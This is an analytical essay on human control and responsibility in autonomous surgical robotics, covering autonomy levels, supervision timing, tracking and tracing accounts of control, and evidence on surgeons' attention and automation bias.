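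Lee and colleagues rate both Senhance, which moves a camera by itself, and AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue, at level 2. The surgeon can reverse a bad camera movement in a second but cannot put prostate tissue back. The surgeon's duties should therefore also depend on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it, and surgeons should watch irreversible actions more closely at every level.

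### Bone milling and bowel suturing compared

The main worked example in the 2019 article compares ROBODOC with STAR, both of which Ficuciello and colleagues treat here as level 2 robots.

ROBODOC prepares the thigh bone for a hip implant. The cavity is planned on a computer workstation from a CT scan, and a robotic arm with a high-speed mill then cuts it. Since the bone is rigid, the surgeon can predict what the scene will look like a minute later. The surgeon mainly has to make sure that the bone hasn't moved from its planned position and that the mill is following the plan, and periodic checks may be enough. If something has shifted, the surgeon can usually stop the mill and leave the bone half cut while the team works out what happened.

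STAR sews bowel, which keeps moving, so the robot's software revises the plan as the markers on the tissue move. A force sensor helps limit the tension on the thread, and the surgeon can adjust the robot's position. The surgeon must watch the bowel and assess how the robot responds to it.

Suppose the markers move 2 millimetres between stitches, and the robot moves the next stitch by 2 millimetres to match. This is the right response if the bowel has slid sideways, but if it has stretched, the same adjustment may leave a gap that leaks. The robot follows its rule and appears to cope well in both cases, so a surgeon who checks only for sudden or clumsy movements would miss the problem. The surgeon has to know what the tissue did and whether the new stitch position suits it.

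Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that STAR arguably demands more vigilance than ROBODOC. This is plausible, but they argue from the nature of the two surgical sites and present no measurements of surgeons supervising either robot. The comparison also mixes two of their own distinctions. The robots work on different sites, but ROBODOC also follows a plan settled before the operation, while STAR keeps revising its own. The example therefore can't separate the vigilance required by soft tissue from that required by adaptive behaviour.

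Newer robots make it easier to separate the two. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes a learned policy for cutting bone in knee replacement. It combines several streams of data to generate the robot's movements and can adapt them during the cut, so the site is rigid but the behaviour is learned. AquaBeam is the reverse, with a treatment map for soft tissue. Setting these beside ROBODOC and the gallbladder robot SRT-H gives four different supervisory jobs:

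| Task | Site | Behaviour | What the surgeon mainly has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip milling (ROBODOC) | Rigid | Follows a plan | Whether the bone has shifted |
| Knee cutting by a learned policy | Rigid | Learned | Whether each adaptation makes sense |
| Prostate removal by waterjet (AquaBeam) | Soft | Follows a map | Whether the tissue still matches the map |
| Gallbladder clipping (SRT-H) | Soft | Learned | Both the state of the tissue and the choice of step |

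The second row shows why bone should not be treated as the easy case. A surgeon used to robots that follow a fixed plan may have learned that only a shift in the bone matters, but a learned policy can make a wrong cut even when the bone stays still. *ArthroCut*'s design partly addresses this by building the cut from small standard movements, which are easier to verify than a free-form path.

Lee and colleagues define a level 2 robot as one that performs preprogrammed, predictable actions and can't set the parameters of its own plan. This removes some of the difficulty, because STAR then belongs at level 3 and no longer shares a level with a robot that only mills to a given plan. Their definition partly accounts for how a robot works, but not for where in the body it operates. Level 2 still includes both AquaBeam, which works on the prostate, and TMINI, which works on the knee.

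### How much time and information is enough?

The scheme requires surgeons to have sufficient time and information and adequate competence, but it does not specify how much of each is enough. This is its most serious weakness, and it affects the backward-looking duties most. If a patient is injured, the surgeon's accusers and defenders both need some standard of adequate supervision to argue about.

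A standard is possible at least for the time between the surgeon's checks on the robot. Let D be the time between the first visible sign of a problem and irreversible harm. Let R be the time the surgeon needs to recognise the problem, decide what to do and stop the robot, including the robot's own stopping time. In the worst case, the sign appears just after a check, and the surgeon sees it only at the next one, I seconds later. The surgeon then prevents the harm only if I + R is no more than D, so the longest safe gap between checks is D − R.

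As a hypothetical example, if a shifted bone would lead to serious damage after 20 seconds and the surgeon needs 2 seconds to respond, checking every 18 seconds is enough. If a misplaced needle does its damage in 3 seconds and the response time is the same, the surgeon must check every second, which is close to continuous attention. If the surgeon also needs 1.5 seconds to judge the robot's own adjustment, the response takes 3.5 seconds, which is too slow to prevent the damage even with continuous attention. Either the robot has to slow down, or something other than the surgeon's vigilance has to prevent the mistake.

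A real standard would have to measure D and R for each procedure and allow for a surgeon who looks at the right moment but sees nothing wrong. Information and competence are harder to quantify, but they can be tested. For level 3, a training centre could mix a few flawed plans in with good ones and count how many of the flawed ones surgeons reject.

Ficuciello and colleagues argue that no single form of control suits all robots. A single figure would contradict that, but different procedures could have different figures, and their scheme has none. The scheme could still be the basis for more exact rules. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes how Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote "if-then" rules for weapons, which link the what, where and how of a mission to the human action it requires. A surgical rule might be that if a robot sews soft tissue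 and revises its own plan, then the surgeon must watch every stitch and have no other task.

Rules like this also need a default for cases nobody has considered. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person should normally choose the target, though a program may suggest options, and that less human control should be allowed only as an internationally agreed exception. Their account of surgical robots has no such default. A reasonable one would be to supervise a new robot as closely as the robot of its kind that needs the most supervision, and to relax this duty only when evidence shows that less supervision is safe.

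Surgery is behind other fields in applying meaningful human control. Researchers on automated driving have developed a model that scores how far each person involved can exert such control, according to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The same article discusses the 2019 scheme but finds no framework for explicitly applying the concept in healthcare. It attributes this to healthcare always having a clear human controller in charge, an explanation that seems complacent given how little the scheme specifies about what that controller needs. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* suggests that standard measures of autonomous systems would help with legal approval. Participants in the workshop behind the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) were still calling for standardised evaluation.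 Such measures would mostly assess the robot, but the surgeon's duties also depend on what the surgeon can do.

### One surgeon or a whole team?

Surgery is done by a team, but the scheme assigns almost every duty to one surgeon. Ficuciello and colleagues say that responsibility should be shared among doctors, other staff, institutions, engineers and manufacturers according to their roles, though they spell out only the surgeon's part. By contrast, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) include support staff from the start in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, as part of what they call a "complex interplay" with robots and practitioners.

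Even in the simplest case, ROBODOC, the surgeon can check less often because somebody else has positioned the patient and secured the leg properly, which keeps the bone still. The scheme gives that person no duty. If it did, the duty would have to include telling the surgeon when something had moved.

The problem is greater when the surgeon is also operating. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) reviews research on robots that assist autonomously while a lead surgeon handles the main instruments, from a console or at the table. The surgeon's instruments may be at level 0 while the assistant robot works at level 2 a few centimetres away. Ficuciello and colleagues describe level 2 supervision as hands-free, but this surgeon's hands are busy. A robot that holds tissue aside may need only an occasional glance, but the surgeon will be least able to check it during the most difficult part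 of the operation.

One solution is to have a second person watch the assistant robot. *NeuroClick* (2026) gives some indication of the drawbacks. It compared two ways of adjusting a microscope during brain surgery: giving commands through an ear-worn device by clicking one's teeth, and asking a team member to do it. Users rated their own control significantly higher with the device, but the task was done faster when they delegated it. The researchers also observed that delegation has greater drawbacks when the other person has to interpret what the surgeon wants.

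Nobody in that study was supervising an autonomous robot, so it only roughly suggests which duties a surgeon could safely hand over. An assistant with a stop button could follow the instruction "stop if the arm touches the liver" well, because it needs little interpretation. Deciding whether a revised row of stitches will hold needs the surgeon's own understanding of the operation, which may take longer to explain to somebody else than the robot takes to sew.

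There is still a good argument for putting one surgeon in charge. When several people share a duty to watch, each may assume that another has noticed the problem. Patients also seem to want one person in charge. All the participants in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present even if the robot performed the surgery, and they wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot was doing each part. The most sensible change to the scheme would leave the final decision with the surgeon and give the other team members specific duties.

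### Levels 4 and 5

Ficuciello and colleagues ended their analysis at level 3. In 2019 they judged that neither commercial nor research robots were likely to reach levels 4 or 5 in the foreseeable future, so any ethics for those levels would be speculation. They went only as far as sketching an extra level below level 4, at which a robot could handle a narrow emergency task without a surgeon's approval.

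They were partly responding to a moral argument in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) that fully autonomous robots could bring good surgery to remote areas. They replied that such robots might be too expensive for this and might end up serving the rich and people whom no surgeon can reach, such as astronauts and soldiers wounded in enemy territory. This is a fair point about who would benefit, but it has no bearing on whether engineers could build the robots.

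The 2019 judgement remains largely accurate for robots in hospitals. Lee and colleagues found no robots above level 3 among those cleared by 2023. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a more recent review, finds that surgeons still have the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover.

The judgement now looks too conservative when applied to research robots. Ficuciello and colleagues describe level 4 as performing an entire procedure under human supervision, and the learned policy that removed appendixes from live rabbits comes fairly close. It does not meet Yang and colleagues' requirement that the robot make medical decisions, such as abandoning the planned operation because of an unexpected finding. Level 5 is still a long way off.

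Some researchers don't want to go that far. The designers of the endoscopic copilot robot say they aim to strengthen levels 2 and 3, and participants in the 2026 workshop thought that robots doing limited subtasks under a surgeon's supervision were the most realistic near-term prospect. These intentions and opinions are weak evidence of how far the technology could go.

Learned policies are already hard to fit into the scheme well below level 4. A surgeon could assign SRT-H a single task, as at level 2, but within that task its software picks the next step or a correction every three seconds. Choosing a step is a small strategic decision, and under the level 3 duty the surgeon should understand such decisions, compare the alternatives and approve one, which nobody can do every three seconds.

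The copilot design avoids this by having the surgeon approve safety limits in advance. The robot may choose only among minor options within those limits. Approving limits differs from approving a plan because the surgeon has to judge a whole range of movements, most of which the robot will never make. No duty in the 2019 scheme quite covers this kind of approval.

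## Can a surgeon be in control without watching every movement?

A surgeon who approves a robot's limits in advance can't inspect each movement it then makes. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, control depends on how the whole system behaves, including the robot's designers, the hospital and the surgeon as well as the machine. If that system meets their two conditions, tracking and tracing, the surgeon could look away for a minute and still be in control. If control instead means watching and correcting movements, this surgeon has given it up.

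### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory about people from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that guidance control makes someone morally responsible for an ordinary action, even if genes, upbringing and circumstances caused it. First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own. This requires them to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those effects, and to have proper evidence for both beliefs.

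Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. Their decision-making doesn't respond to a reason they accept. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important question by tossing a coin owns the result, because they knew the process was random and chose to rely on it.

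The theory suits robots because, as the coin example shows, a person can hand part of a decision to a device and remain responsible for what follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply to that whole process the test that Fischer and Ravizza applied to a mind.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition, adapted from the idea of responsiveness to reasons, requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery separate those people from the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since a robot that detects the scene incorrectly can't act on anyone's reasons.

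The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis final. A viewer goes to make coffee while Federer is beating Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same players. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for that match, switches off and concludes that he has won this year's title. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and had good grounds, but they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Besides producing a correct result, a system that tracks facts or reasons would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different.

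A machine learning system can fail this test even when all its answers are correct. One program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition adapts ownership. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must meet both of these requirements:

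- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything when the crash happens, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

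### A clip on the wrong duct

A hypothetical gallbladder removal shows how the conditions work. Bile leaves the gallbladder through the cystic duct, which joins the main duct running from the liver to the bowel. The surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct but leave the main duct intact, so nobody may place a clip until they have identified the anatomy.

Suppose a learned policy controls the robot that clips the cystic duct during gallbladder removal. Its designers trained it only on recordings that start after an expert has exposed and identified that duct. This patient's gallbladder is badly inflamed, and scar tissue has pulled the main bile duct to where the cystic duct usually lies. The policy proposes a clip on "the left tube". The surgeon studies the picture for 20 seconds and approves the clip, and the robot places it on the main bile duct.

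The policy did not respond to the rule. It placed the clip although no one had identified the duct, just as it would have if someone had. In the training recordings, an expert had always identified the tube in that position, much as wolves nearly always came with snow. Tests on similarly prepared gallbladders could have produced a perfect score without exposing the problem.

However, the tracking condition applies to the whole system, which includes the surgeon. Imagine 1,000 such operations, of which 50 have unclear anatomy. The policy proposes a clip in all 50, but the surgeons refuse in 45 and dissect further. The policy alone follows the rule in none of the 50 cases, while the system follows it in 90%. In the other five, some clips will land on the cystic duct by luck. Those patients come to no harm, but the system still fails to track the rule, because it would have placed the clip either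 way.

One wrong clip therefore doesn't show whether the system tracked the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reliability threshold for each purpose, but they don't offer one for surgery. A 90% threshold looks far too low for an injury this serious.

Tracing depends on what people knew. Suppose the engineers know that every recording began after the duct had been identified. They assume that surgeons will check the anatomy, and don't regard a wrong clip as their own responsibility. The surgeon accepts responsibility for the patient, but takes the proposal as a sign that the software has identified the duct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers, who understand the machine, and military commanders, who feel answerable for it, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

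There would be no gap if the surgeon's training had covered this limit and the surgeon had ignored it. The outcome would then trace back to the surgeon, who was in a position to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check feasible. A manufacturer that buried the limit in a technical appendix would have failed in the designer's duty.

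### Where the surgeon's time and information give a different answer

Ficuciello and colleagues would ask whether the surgeon had enough time and information for an informed judgement. Twenty seconds may well be enough time, but whether the information was enough depends on what the surgeon needs to know. If a clear view of the anatomy is enough, the surgeon had control and misjudged what they saw. If the surgeon also needs to know what the policy can't do, they lacked control, which agrees with the conclusion on tracing. The wider reading fits Ficuciello and colleagues better, because they want surgeons to understand the rationale for a robot's strategy.

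The two accounts differ more clearly when the details change:

| Version of the case | Judged by the surgeon's time and information | Judged by tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon has 20 seconds and a clear view, but doesn't know the policy's limit | Control on the narrow reading of "information", none on the wider one | No control, because nobody both understands the limit and feels answerable |
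| The surgeon has one second to object, but the robot reliably waits until a colleague has identified the duct, and the head of surgery understands and answers for this arrangement | No control over the clip | Control |
| The surgeon has time, knows the limit and reliably checks the duct independently | Control | Control |
| The surgeon has one second, and nothing else enforces the rule | No control | No control |

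CyberKnife, a radiotherapy robot, is a real example of the second row. Its clinicians approve the method it uses to follow the tumour, not each correction. Ficuciello and colleagues also accept this arrangement, because they hold that the clinician exercises control by reviewing the plan. Tracking explains why the review is enough, because the corrections still serve the clinicians' reasons when the tumour moves.

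The tracking account is better at showing who besides the surgeon must act, but it gives the surgeon little help during those 20 seconds. The two accounts work best together, because a surgeon's approval can make the system respond to reasons only if the surgeon has the time and information to refuse.

### Near and distant reasons

A system can respond to one of a person's reasons while working against another. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) therefore ranks reasons by how closely they influence what a machine does. For a car, the intention to turn the wheel is near, the plan to get home is more distant, and traffic law and social norms are more distant still. Distant reasons usually come earlier and are more complex. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a delay does not change the ranking. A rover on Mars may respond to its operator's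 steering 14 minutes late, but the intention to steer is still the nearest reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car responded well to the driver's near intentions, and would have slowed if he had braked. It did not respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely. It didn't detect the truck or the fact that he wasn't ready to take over, so it never slowed down and pulled off the road. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. Likewise, in gallbladder surgery, a robot that would not clip until someone had identified the duct would do more by itself than one that clipped on command, but it would serve the surgeon's purpose better.

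They propose two rules to show how a machine might rank reasons. The machine responds to a near reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that pass, it responds to the nearest. In their example, a driver wants to go home without stopping at a crash. His car overrides the accelerator and pulls over, because his wish to leave conflicts with the legal duty to help, which is a more distant reason. They stress that other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

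These rules can fail in surgery. Suppose a vessel bleeds inside a region that a virtual fixture protects, and the surgeon pushes towards it to clamp the vessel. The robot resists because the push conflicts with the planned boundary, which is the more distant reason. But the boundary now conflicts with an even more distant reason, keeping the patient alive. Read literally, the rules exclude both the boundary and the push, so the robot keeps blocking the surgeon to enforce a boundary that is no longer justified. A better procedure would start with the most distant reason and work inwards, discarding whatever conflicts with the reasons already accepted. It would then discard the boundary and allow the surgeon's movement.

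The robot would still have to distinguish an emergency from a slip of the hand, and both may produce the same push. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer a similar worry by pointing out that the device needn't understand reasons itself, since people elsewhere in the system can. Here that person is the surgeon, who needs a quick way to signal that the push is deliberate.

### Four properties to design for

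Designers need something more concrete than a demand that a system respond to reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have. Its examples are automated cars and hiring software, but each property corresponds to something that went wrong in the gallbladder case.

The system should have an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical boundaries. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify the situations in which a system ought or ought not to operate. A clipping robot's domain might exclude badly inflamed gallbladders because the policy can't handle them. It should also exclude any operation in which no person has identified the duct, even if the robot would probably identify it correctly.

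People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The phrase "the left tube" shows how these can diverge. Like SRT-H's instructions, it specifies only a position in the picture, but a surgeon could easily take it to mean "the cystic duct". The surgeon would then believe the robot had identified the anatomy when it had only located a tube on the left.

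Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. They object to giving someone the final say and then using them as a scapegoat. The surgeon had full authority to refuse the clip, but was much less able to judge the proposal without knowing how the policy worked. By their principle, the surgeon should bear a smaller share of the responsibility unless the hospital or manufacturer supplies the missing knowledge.

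Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to human decisions. The engineer selecting the training recordings should realise at the time that the choice is moral as well as technical. After an injury, investigators should be able to find that choice, along with the hospital's decision to use the robot and the surgeon's approval of the clip. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

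They consider all four properties necessary, but not enough to guarantee meaningful control. Each property is a matter of degree, and they don't specify how much of each a particular use requires.

### What surgery tests that weapons and cars do not

The person at risk in surgery is known and has usually consented, unlike the people endangered by weapons or the pedestrians endangered by passing cars. A surgical system can therefore respond to the reasons of one particular patient. A man having prostate tissue removed may prefer a cautious treatment map that protects sexual function, even if his symptoms improve less. If the software would have drawn the same map for a man with the opposite preference, it has not tracked his reasons. But he can't revise his preference under anaesthetic, so someone has to apply it to circumstances he may never have considered.

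A surgeon has a professional duty to their patient that a passing doctor doesn't have. By contrast, a commander must follow the laws of war but doesn't act for the target's benefit, and a driver owes roughly the same care to everyone on the road. Philosophers call the reasons that come from a duty like the surgeon's agent-relative, because they apply to a particular person. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking account must accept such reasons if tracking is to help settle who is responsible. The account would then be incompatible with theories on which every reason applies equally to everyone, including many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. This is a serious problem for a general theory of control, but a smaller one in surgery, where professional ethics already accepts such duties.

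Surgeons are also trained and licensed, while anyone with an ordinary licence can buy a partly automated car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest new training and licensing for drivers of these cars, and hospitals already have the institutions for this. But a skilled surgeon doesn't necessarily understand a robot's learned policy. Ficuciello and colleagues identify a further problem in microsurgery, where automation is partly meant to let less experienced surgeons offer operations that few can now perform. If only the most experienced surgeons can supervise the robot properly, the less experienced surgeons it is meant to help will be the least able to control it.

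Some surgical robots resist the surgeon's hand when it pushes against a boundary. Cars can also override drivers, as in John's case, but John had a bad reason for accelerating. A surgeon who pushes against a boundary may have felt or seen something that the planning software did not account for. Surgery therefore tests whether a system can resist a mistaken push and yield to a justified one, even though it receives both through the same instrument.

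The military debate has partly moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The paper argues that the older concept assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It favours a model based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.

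Their criticism applies to demands that a person approve every attack. It is less fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who explicitly say that a controller can be distant in time and space. Mission command resembles a surgeon setting limits for a robot and letting it choose among small movements. The analogy does not extend to risk, because a commander may accept losses for the sake of a mission, while a surgeon should generally accept only risks that the patient has agreed to.

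### Whose reasons should prevail?

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the system and the circumstances, and may be a matter of moral disagreement. The scale of near and distant reasons doesn't settle the question either, because a more distant reason isn't necessarily more important. A hospital's policy of finishing each gallbladder removal within an hour is more distant than a surgeon's intention to slow down, and under the two example rules the policy would take precedence.

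Suppose the anatomy is unclear during a gallbladder removal. The patient wants the gallbladder out safely, by keyhole surgery if possible. The hospital wants the operating room free in 15 minutes, and the manufacturer has set the robot to propose a clip as soon as its software reaches a certain confidence. The surgeon wants to keep dissecting and should prevail, because more dissection serves what the patient agreed to. For the same reason, if the surgeon were in a hurry and the robot would not place a clip, the surgeon should not override it.

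This suggests ranking reasons by how they relate to the patient. The patient's consent sets the outer limit, although a patient can't require a surgeon to operate unsafely. Within that limit, rules that protect patients, such as identifying the duct, should normally outrank the surgeon's convenience, and the surgeon should decide how to apply them to unexpected anatomy. The hospital's concern for its other patients is legitimate, but it should affect staffing and scheduling, not where a clip goes.

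Everyone should respect a manufacturer's warning that the robot can't handle inflamed tissue, because it describes a limit of the robot's abilities. The manufacturer's wish to make the product look fast should carry no weight. But the manufacturer chooses the settings before any patient arrives, so its ranking of these reasons may prevail without any discussion.

### Is this kind of control too hard to measure?

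Tracking concerns what a system would have done in situations that didn't occur. Nobody can observe those directly, so a successful operation is weak evidence of tracking. For instance, SRT-H's eight successes can't show whether it would have held back from an unidentified duct, because someone had prepared the anatomy in all eight.

The best reply is that researchers can create the missing situations. In a simulator or on tissue, they can change one fact or reason at a time and check whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. To test the duct rule, they would give surgeons working with the robot cases with unclear anatomy and count the premature clips. If there were none in 300 representative cases, they could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. They can test the response to a patient's preferences in the same way, by entering a different preference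 and seeing whether the plan changes.

Such tests can't cover reasons that nobody thought to include. The engineers who left inflamed gallbladders out of the training recordings might well leave them out of the test too. A test also can't determine what failure rate is acceptable, because that is a moral decision. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reduce the difficulty by treating tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, so designers can compare two versions without agreeing on a pass mark. Work continues on applying the idea to cars, as in Suryana's dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

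Philosophers also disagree about what tests should look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under control and still serve bad ends. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war, and it does what the commander wants. A hospital that knowingly let a robot skip identification to save time would be in the same position. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action. On that view, the hospital's robot would seem to fail the tracking condition even if it carried out the policy exactly. Veluwenkamp's version is the better design target for surgery, since patients shouldn't want a robot that efficiently serves a bad policy. But the original version makes it obvious that the hospital is to blame.

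### Can control spread over many people be nobody's?

People who share a duty may each rely on the others to carry it out, and this risk extends beyond the operating room to designers and managers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss this as the "problem of many hands", and add that it gets worse when many devices interact. In the gallbladder case, the engineers relied on the surgeon, the surgeon relied on the software, and the hospital may have relied on both.

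The tracing condition is meant to prevent this. At least one person must both understand the machine and know that they are answerable for it, so it isn't enough for that knowledge to be spread across a group. Records of each decision make it easier to identify that person within the organisation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, so it is more than a way to find someone to blame afterwards.

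This answers the worry about responsibility well, but it leaves a practical problem. One person is enough to satisfy the condition, and that person could be an engineer in another country who understands the policy perfectly and fully accepts responsibility for it but can't clamp a bleeding vessel. Surgery needs a stricter version that also requires someone in the operating room to understand the robot's relevant limits and be able to act before the harm is irreversible. That person can safely look away during movements the system has been shown to handle well, but not while it clips a duct that nobody has identified.

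## When does supervision fail to give control?

A surgeon supervising a robot has to catch its mistakes before they cause lasting harm. The surgeon may not notice that something is wrong, or may notice but misjudge it. They may judge it correctly but stop the robot too late. Or they may stop it in time but lack the skill to finish the operation by hand. These failures need different remedies. A louder alarm, for instance, doesn't help a surgeon who has never done the operation without the robot.

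There is little direct evidence on any of them. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* covers 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, all done on simulators, physical models or tissue removed from the body. For the 19 systems that work alongside a teleoperating surgeon, it lists results such as speed, workload and camera view quality, but none about a surgeon taking over after the robot failed. Most of what is known therefore comes from surgeons using related technology, or from other fields.

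### The surgeon does not notice

People concentrating on one task often miss something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on the subject, four of them about surgical displays that overlay extra information on the camera image.

In the first of these experiments, by Dixon and colleagues, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Some saw only the ordinary picture, while others also saw the outlines of arteries and optic nerves. The researchers had planted two surprises, a loose screw and an optic nerve in the wrong place. The outlines made the steering more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people with outlines noticed either surprise, compared with 12 of the 17 without them.

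Marcus and colleagues found a similar pattern among 50 medical students and junior doctors. Nine of the ten who worked without image guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, but only 14 of the 40 who had some form of guidance did.

A fourth experiment suggests that workload may matter more than the display. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation, and the overlays made no substantial difference to what they noticed. But 39 of them also had to count the movements of two instruments, and only 3 of these noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed a suture in the centre. A surgeon using their own instruments while an assistant robot holds tissue at the edge of the view is in a similar position to the people who were counting.

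As Hults and colleagues point out, the groups in these experiments were mostly small, and some experiments contained two surprises, so anyone who spotted one had a reason to look for another. The participants also had no robot to supervise. A surgeon who has been told to watch a robotic arm expects that it might slip and should be better at noticing a slip than a stray screw, so the results apply more to failures that nobody has warned the surgeon about.

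Automation can also free up attention. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, a robot that cleared blood by itself let people finish a task faster and with less mental effort than when they controlled the suction themselves. Whether a robot makes the surgeon more or less observant probably depends on whether supervising it takes less effort than the work it replaces.

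A robot running a learned policy is hard to supervise. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that if the human decides when to intervene, they must monitor the robot continuously and predict what it will do next. If they wait for a visibly bad movement, they may intervene too late. Alternatively, the robot can signal for help, but only if it can detect that something is going wrong.

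The rest of the team may not catch what the surgeon misses. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how surgeons at a teleoperation console can become absorbed in the picture and lose track of the room, and reports that collisions between robotic arms and the bedside assistant are common. The bedside team can also disengage, because the surgeon controls more of the instruments and the team has less to do. These robots have no autonomy, but a robot that worked by itself could leave the surgeon with less to do, and the surgeon could disengage for the same reason.

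### The surgeon notices but misjudges

A surgeon may look carefully at a bad proposal from a robot and still approve it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The clearest measurement of this bias comes from radiology, so it is only indirect evidence about surgery. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

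| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right or absent from dispute | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column covers the mammograms for which the software's suggestion was correct. Experience reduced the bias, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A surgeon approving a cutting plan faces a similar choice, but may have stronger grounds for disagreeing if they have also examined the patient.

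Some evidence from surgeons supports this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 difficult heart surgery cases. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from approval to disapproval and only 2.59% the other way, so their initial mistake was more often to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. They were judging text at a desk, without the time pressure of supervising a robot.

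An experiment on a surgical simulator tested how assistance affects a person's understanding of the anatomy. Fourteen medical students and newly qualified doctors drilled infected bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, close to the facial nerve and a large vein. Each did the operation once by hand and once with a system that tracked the drill and stopped it at a boundary marked on the CT scan. Participants injured the vein in three of the 14 manual operations and injured nothing in the assisted ones.

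Halfway through, the researchers interrupted the participants to question them. With assistance, they judged the drill's distance from the important structures just as well as by hand, but they correctly answered an average of only 1.0 out of 3 questions about the patient's particular anatomy, compared with 1.64 by hand. This was the only one of four measures of awareness to fall significantly, so the effect is weak. Still, the assisted operations were safer even though the participants understood the anatomy slightly less well. A good safety record therefore doesn't prove that the surgeon could recognise when the boundary was in the wrong place.

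The assistance also often stopped the drill for technical reasons, such as a blocked camera. Participants then had to look up from the microscope to find out why. They rated their frustration at 15.0 out of 20 with the assistance, compared with 6.4 when drilling by hand. Surgeons who learn that most stops are technical may ignore one that warns of real danger.

### The surgeon cannot act in time

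From the moment a danger becomes visible, the instrument keeps moving until the robot has stopped:

**distance travelled = speed × (detection time + reaction time + stopping time)**

This slightly overstates the distance, because the instrument slows down as it stops. For three speeds and three total response times, the distances are:

| Instrument speed | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 2.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
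| 2 mm/s | 1 mm | 2 mm | 5.4 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 5 mm | 10 mm | 27 mm |
| 50 mm/s | 25 mm | 50 mm | 135 mm |

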